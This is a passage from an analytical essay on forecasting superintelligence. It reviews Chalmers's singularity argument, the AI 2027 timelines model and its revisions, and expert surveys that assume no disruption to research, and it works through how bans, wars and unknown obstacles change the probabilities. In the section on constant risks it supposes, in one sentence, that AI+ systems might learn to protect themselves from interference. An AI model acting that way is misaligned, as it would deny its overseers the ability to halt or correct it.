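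One of Stanford's main examples is Charles Darwin's theory of inheritance, which held that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles that gather to form the offspring. The parent's body would then cause the child's features. According to Stanford, Darwin did not conceive of the alternative that parent and child resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Darwin's evidence did not rule out this idea, and later biologists adopted it.

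Someone also reasons by elimination if they review the known structural obstacles, find none convincing and conclude that a self-amplifying capacity must exist. Chalmers offers positive arguments too, such as the one from brain emulation, so his case doesn't depend entirely on the completeness of his list. But the proportionality thesis has less positive support than the other premises, and an unconceived obstacle would weaken that premise the most.

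Unconceived possibilities can also make a singularity more likely. Nobody working on AI in 2010 had thought of the transformer, and Chalmers's argument requires only one class of systems that can improve itself far enough. Surprises are more likely to defeat a plan that depends on one method and dozens of successive steps than the general claim that some method will work. The problem of unconceived alternatives is therefore a reason to be less confident in either outcome, not simply a reason to expect failure.

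### A forecast that put a number on the unknown

*AI 2027* is a widely read scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with the forecasting company FutureSearch on *Timelines Forecast*, which estimates when the scenario's first major milestone, the superhuman coder, would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do all the coding in AI research. With 5% of its computing budget, a company could run 30 times as many of these coders as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

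Their preferred method starts when AI matches the best human engineers on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. It then adds time for the gaps between doing well on such tests and doing the real work. The last row of their table is for "unknown unknowns". These are the central estimates in months:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
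| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The estimates in months assume the 2024 pace of progress, and the model shortens them as AI begins to speed up research. Unknown obstacles account for roughly 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. These shares are approximate because medians don't add up exactly.

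Including the row was good practice, but the forecast does little to justify the numbers in it. Lifland and Jurkovic give no reasons for theirs. FutureSearch gives the same reasons, word for word, as it does for its figure for working without feedback. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz later named communication between AI agents as the top contender for an unforeseen difficulty. A team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part, and how to combine the results. This is a sensible candidate, but once someone has named it, it deserves its own row, and the allowance for the unknown has to cover the rest.

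*Comments on AI 2027* contains the objection that people have poor intuitions about what a task requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. One reply is that with earlier tests, it was usually clearer that passing them would leave AI far from general intelligence, although people did once think a machine would need general intelligence to master chess.

In this row, Lifland also treats the unknown purely as a delay. He thinks there is an 80% chance that the unlisted gaps would take between 1 and 30 months. The bell-shaped curve he fits to the logarithm of that time gives about a 1% chance of more than ten years and about a one in 40,000 chance of more than a century. This might be reasonable for the last few problems in automating coding, but it would be extremely confident as an estimate of whether an unlisted obstacle could defeat Chalmers's prediction.

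### Mistakes in the model

A physicist who worked through the published code argued that nobody can check guesses about gaps in a technology that doesn't exist yet. The physicist also objected to a curve that Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40% to 45% probability. On this curve, the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so AI could do tasks of any length by the end of 2028, even if it had started with tasks that take a nanosecond.

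Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. One can defend the curve as an approximation over a short range. But if the curve is wrong, the error is in the model's equations, which an allowance for further gaps in what AI can do was not meant to cover.

In a May 2025 update, Lifland moved the model's median from December 2028 to March 2030, partly because the first version had not properly accounted for diminishing returns to research. This 15-month change was nearly three times his allowance for unknown unknowns.

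In December the forecasters replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the new one puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, mainly because of better modelling rather than new evidence. With Lifland's estimates, the new date is five years later than the one from the simpler of the two earlier 2025 methods. About two of those years arise because the earlier method overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone, partly because of diminishing returns and a bug. Another year arises because it ignored the computing power that experiments need.

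Economists had already written about diminishing returns and compute bottlenecks, and the forecasters knew of these obstacles, but their model handled them badly or left them out. Any probability set aside for unlisted obstacles therefore has to cover ordinary mistakes as well as the discovery of new obstacles.

In the later model, most of this reserve is outside the calculation. Lifland moved his median for a fully automated coder from late 2030 to the middle of 2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. He also moved the date by which he is 90% confident it will exist from 2062 to 2085. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo added one year and kept a 6% chance that general AI will still not exist in 2050. These adjustments are still judgments, but they leave more room for an obstacle that lasts for decades.

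Lifland had some reason to trust this approach. In April 2025 he had moved his overall median for the superhuman coder to 2030 because of unknown unknowns, and he later thought that date looked better than the model's. But by spring 2026 the surprises favored earlier dates. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount.

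### The record of AI predictions

Longer records of AI predictions show more failures. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Every prediction whose date had passed was wrong.

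This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Until human-level AI exists, every expired prediction of its arrival must be a failure, even if the AI arrives a year later. The failures are also not independent, since they all follow from the fact that human-level AI had not arrived by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala found that experts predicted much as other people did, but Katja Grace later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her.

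Some old predictions of human-level AI may yet prove accurate. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted it by 2010 and then revised the date to 2040, but around 2000 Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each expected it in the late 2020s. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes such forecasts, which compared computers with the brain, as surprisingly good for their time.

Past failures can also be evidence without a theory of AI. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a first success from the number of past failures alone, assuming we initially know nothing about how likely success is. If we count each year since the field began in 1956 as a failed trial, the rule gives human-level AI about an 11% chance of arriving by 2035 and an 80% chance by 2310. The calculation is crude because it ignores how much research people do each year. Still, it shows that seventy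 years of failure are strong evidence against confident forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon, but very weak evidence against Chalmers's first premise, which allows centuries.

Sceptics have recently made large errors of their own. In 2021 forecasters expected the best AI system to score about 13% the following summer on MATH, a set of competition problems, but it scored 50%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament discussed earlier, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Kokotajlo says he is unimpressed by most talk of limits because AI has overcome one supposed limit after another. But he thinks learning continually on the job and learning from less data might be real obstacles.

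Enthusiasts were wrong about when AI would match people at everything, and sceptics were wrong about how soon it would pass particular tests. Both could go on being wrong if passing a test keeps revealing further gaps. Neither group's track record covers the step from AI+ to AI++, which nobody has yet been in a position to attempt.

### Preparing for obstacles nobody has thought of

A forecaster can reserve some probability for unknown obstacles, as Lifland and Jurkovic reserved time for them. Given the results with the car, she should probably double or triple her first guess, and she should include obstacles that never go away. She should also divide the reserve between defeaters and false premises before she knows the outcome. This improves her forecast, but it doesn't make the argument easier to refute, because a defender with a large reserve for unlisted defeaters can explain almost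 any failure.

Base rates from other technologies can account for obstacles nobody has listed, because they include failures from any cause. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control fusion energy within twenty years, and commercial fusion power still doesn't exist. But Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. The forecast therefore depends on the comparison chosen, and a forecaster who compares AI++ with fusion will expect long delays that one who compares it with aircraft may not. No earlier technology could design its own successor, so any base rate is at best a starting point.

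Naming defeaters in advance does more to answer the charge that the argument can't be refuted. Fusion research offers a partial example, because in 1976 American officials published a plan with several levels of funding and warned that at a low enough level a practical reactor might never be built. Funding later fell far short of what the faster schedules required. Supporters who blame a lack of money are therefore citing an obstacle that was named in advance, although the plan can't show that more money would have been enough.

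A list of checkable conditions, like the one suggested earlier, would do the same for Chalmers's argument. The list can't include an obstacle nobody has thought of, so it needs a default rule that any failure it doesn't cover counts against the premises. This rule would sometimes be unfair. If a quarter of unlisted obstacles were defeaters, the rule would give the wrong answer in a quarter of such cases, but letting the defender call every unlisted obstacle a defeater would give the wrong answer in three-quarters of them.

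The rule could allow an exception for an unforeseen event that clearly stopped capable people from working, such as a solar storm that destroyed the world's power grids. The defender would have to show that the event did comparable damage to other industries. The shortage of human writing would not qualify, because people and laboratories carried on as before and only the AI systems stopped improving, so the shortage would count against the amplification premise.

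## Forecasts that assume no disruption

Setting aside some probability for unlisted obstacles does little good if a forecast also leaves out wars and bans. Many of the best-known forecasts of advanced AI do so because the people who ran the surveys told respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt research. The answers are therefore conditional, in much the same way as Chalmers's conclusion, which is qualified by "absent defeaters". But they also include dates and probabilities, so we can estimate how much difference the condition makes.

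### What the forecasters assumed

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is close to what Chalmers calls AI. They asked respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and to name the years by which such a system would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

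Respondents could also tick "never". Seven did so for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. Someone who ticks "never" for 90% thinks the chance that no such system exists will always be above one in ten, even if science continues undisturbed. Most of these people probably doubted that AI was possible, rather than expecting a defeater. The published medians therefore exclude most defeaters by assumption, along with some of the strongest doubts about the premises. If we count "never" as later than any year, the median for the 90% date moves from the middle of the years people named to about three-fifths of the way through them, from earliest to latest.

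Müller and Bostrom also asked about superintelligence. Respondents estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 75% overall, 50% among the most cited AI researchers and 90% among people who had attended conferences on general AI. This time respondents had to assume only that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. Some may have allowed for a war or a ban in this answer but not in the earlier one. Multiplying the two medians gives at least a 38% chance of superintelligence by 2070, but it is unclear which disruptions that figure allows for.

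AI Impacts adopted the same assumption for its surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts uses a stricter definition, which requires that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", which is similar to Chalmers's distinction between a capacity and its manifestation. A researcher who expected governments to ban the use of such machines could still have given an early date.

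The latest edition was published in September 2026, but its 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024. The edition's 50% date is 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. This edition presumably also assumes no disruption, because the questions in the 2023 edition were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

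The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, announced in August 2026 that its future forecasts would be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible". In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company would choose such an AI over a team of the world's best human researchers.

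These assumptions exclude different defeaters. The table also includes a smaller survey that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom ran in 2011. Müller and Bostrom quote its wording.

| Forecast | Assumption | Excludes a world war? | Excludes a ban? | Excludes a loss of interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | No global catastrophe halts progress | Yes | No | No |
| Müller and Bostrom; AI Impacts | No major negative disruption of science | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
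| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Progress as fast as technically feasible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | No | Yes | Probably |

The second row is uncertain because a worldwide ban on AI research would stop only one branch of science, and respondents may have disagreed about whether that counts as a major disruption. This uncertainty is significant if Chalmers is right that motivational defeaters are the most likely kind.

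The AI Futures Project says that assuming no disruption makes its forecasts more informative than trying to account for various levels of slowdown. That is a good reason if the forecasts are meant to help people decide whether to slow down. Someone deciding whether to close a flood barrier needs to know how high the water would rise if the barrier stayed open. But a conditional forecast is less useful to someone who can't affect the decision and only wants to know what will happen.

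### Dates without their conditions

Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the median dates without stating the assumption. AI Impacts has been more careful. The journal abstract of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* introduces the 2047 date with "If science continues undisrupted", and Grace (2022) reminded readers of the previous edition that all its estimates were conditional.

Press reports often leave the condition out. PYMNTS's headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, omits it, as does VentureBeat's headline about the same survey, though VentureBeat's article includes it. Portfolio gives the 2042 date unconditionally in an otherwise careful article, which explains the 10% response rate and warns that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

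In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the AI Futures Project now predicted superintelligence in 2034. The newspaper could hardly have said whether that date allowed for non-technical slowdowns, because the forecasters had not settled on an assumption. They admitted in August that their supplementary materials had implied such an allowance, although some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed no such slowdowns.

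Lifland and colleagues say in the title of their November post that the intelligence explosion looks like it will happen in 2027 "after all", but they state the condition that nothing disrupts progress only in the text. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a similar unconditional statement by Kokotajlo. Yet the forecasters want a disruption. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, they call it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says the dates move later if companies or governments limit the pace.

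The November condition will also make the forecast hard to score. Twenty days after the post, Anthropic announced its pretraining delay. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2028, the forecasters could call this delay a substantial slowdown, and a critic could reply that six weeks at one company is not substantial. The forecasters could prevent this dispute by stating now how many months of delay at the leading companies would void the forecast.

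### Allowing for disruptions

To remove the condition, we need to know how likely a disruption is and how likely superintelligence would be if one occurred. A disruption here means an event such as a great war or a worldwide ban, whether or not it turns out to prevent superintelligence and so counts as a defeater. If S is superintelligence by some date and D is a disruption before then:

P(S) = P(S | no D) × P(no D) + P(S | D) × P(D)

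Suppose a reader thinks superintelligence is 90% likely without a disruption and 20% likely with one, and that there is a 60% chance of no disruption. Her overall probability of superintelligence is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 62%. If she thought the chance of no disruption was only 30%, it would be 41%.

A small yearly risk is enough to produce a figure like 60%. If the chance of a disruption is 0.5% each year, the chance of avoiding one is about 61% over a century and about 22% over three centuries. These figures overstate the danger to a forecast, because a war in year 80 cannot prevent something that happened in year 50.

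A 0.5% yearly risk of disruption has little effect on a forecast for the near future. The 2042 date in the latest AI Impacts survey was 18 years away when respondents gave it, so this risk would reduce the 50% chance only to about 46%, even if every disruption prevented high-level machine intelligence. The wording of the question had a much larger effect. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the 50% date was 2098. That date was 74 years away, so the same yearly risk could reduce the 50% chance to about 35%.

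Disasters matter even less to a forecast for 2027, but a deliberate slowdown could matter a lot. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, presumably on the same assumption as their main forecast. If there were a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay its arrival until 2028 or later, the range would fall to about 25% to 46%.

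### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a different kind of conditional forecast. The institute asked its panellists how likely most of them were to agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in what year they expected this if it happened. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

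The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

The 80% figure allows for disruption, since the remaining 20% has to cover wars, bans, false premises, arrival after 2100 and a panel that cannot agree. The dates, however, are conditional on AGI arriving, so they exclude every obstacle that would prevent it this century, including the structural ones that the "absent defeaters" clause would leave in.

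Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives an unconditional chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore around 2057 or 2058. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast without mentioning the condition, so a reader could easily take it to mean an even chance of AGI by then.

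These results are approximate, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other. In a panel of three, for example, the first expert might be certain that AGI will arrive before 2100 but give only a 30% chance that, if so, it will come by 2050. The second might answer 80% and 90%, and the third 50% and 50%. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives 30%, 72% and 25%, with a median of 30%. The two methods agree if the experts who are most confident of AGI also expect it soonest. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

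The panellists were also predicting their own collective opinion, which may lag behind the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after readers pointed out an error involving a question framed this way.

### Why constant risks mislead

The same arithmetic applies to generations of AI. If there is a 1% chance at each of 100 generations that something intervenes and ends the series, the series has about a 37% chance of reaching the end. This calculation assumes that the risk is the same for each generation and that the risks are independent, and neither assumption is likely to hold.

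Restraint may grow as capability grows, as it did when OpenAI imposed its strictest controls on Astra. Suppose a series has ten stages, and the chance of a permanent halt is 1% at the first, 2% at the second and so on up to 10% at the last. About 57% of such series would finish. A forecaster who assumed that the risk would stay at 1% would expect 90% to finish. But the risk could instead fall if governments became more afraid of losing a race or if AI+ systems learned to protect themselves from interference.

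Faster generations leave less time for disasters. At a constant yearly risk of 0.5%, 100 generations of a week each take less than two years and have about a 99% chance of finishing. If each generation takes three years, all 100 take 300 years and the chance falls to 22%. A fixed risk per generation makes sense for dangers that come from building each system, such as an accident or intervention by a frightened government, but not for an asteroid or a war with unrelated causes.

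Not knowing the true risk also changes the result. Suppose the 1% risk per generation is an average of two equally likely possibilities, zero risk and a 2% risk. The series is certain to finish in the first case and has about a 13% chance in the second, so its overall chance is about 57% rather than 37%. The result differs because the generations are no longer independent. If fifty pass without trouble, we have good evidence that the risk is low.

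AI progress can itself cause a ban. Suppose a reader gives an 80% chance that AI++ would arrive by 2310 if nobody tried to stop it. She expects governments to react to AI progress, so she puts the chance of a permanent ban at 50% if AI is on course for AI++ and at 10% if it is not. Her overall chance of no ban is then 58%. If she multiplies 80% by 58%, she gets a 46% chance of AI++, but the correct answer is 40%, because a ban prevents half of the cases in which AI++ would have arrived. Her mistake is to treat 80% as the chance of AI++ given that no ban occurs. That chance is only about 69%, because the absence of a ban is evidence that AI is not on course for AI++.

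The AI Futures Project's August forecasts are like the reader's 80% because they describe how fast AI would progress if nobody held it back. The forecasters hope that rapid progress will make a slowdown more likely. If it does, multiplying their forecasts by the chance of no slowdown would give too high a figure.

### Measurements and guesses

Most of the inputs to these calculations are opinions. The surveys show fairly well what their respondents thought, but AI Impacts' two 50% dates are 56 years apart, which suggests that many researchers have no settled view. The 80% and the dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are also judgments about an event that has never happened.

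Lifland and colleagues had something closer to a measurement. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in November 2026 METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The estimate also concerns how fast AI is improving now, and does not show whether anyone will stop that progress.

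The chances of a disruption are guesses. The expert survey on nuclear war discussed earlier implies a risk of about 0.25% a year, but the catastrophe it covers might not slow AI at all. The AI Futures forecasters' allowances for unknown problems do not provide an estimate either, because they mostly cover faults in the model. Halstead, for example, reduced the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, while still assuming that progress would be as fast as technically feasible. Nobody has measured the chance that superintelligence would follow a disruption, so the 20% used here is only an illustration.

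A rough guess at the chance of a disruption may be enough to decide whether superintelligence is more likely than not. If superintelligence is 90% likely without a disruption and 20% likely with one, its overall probability is above one half whenever the chance of avoiding a disruption is above about 43%. If a disruption would rule out superintelligence, that chance has to be above about 56%.
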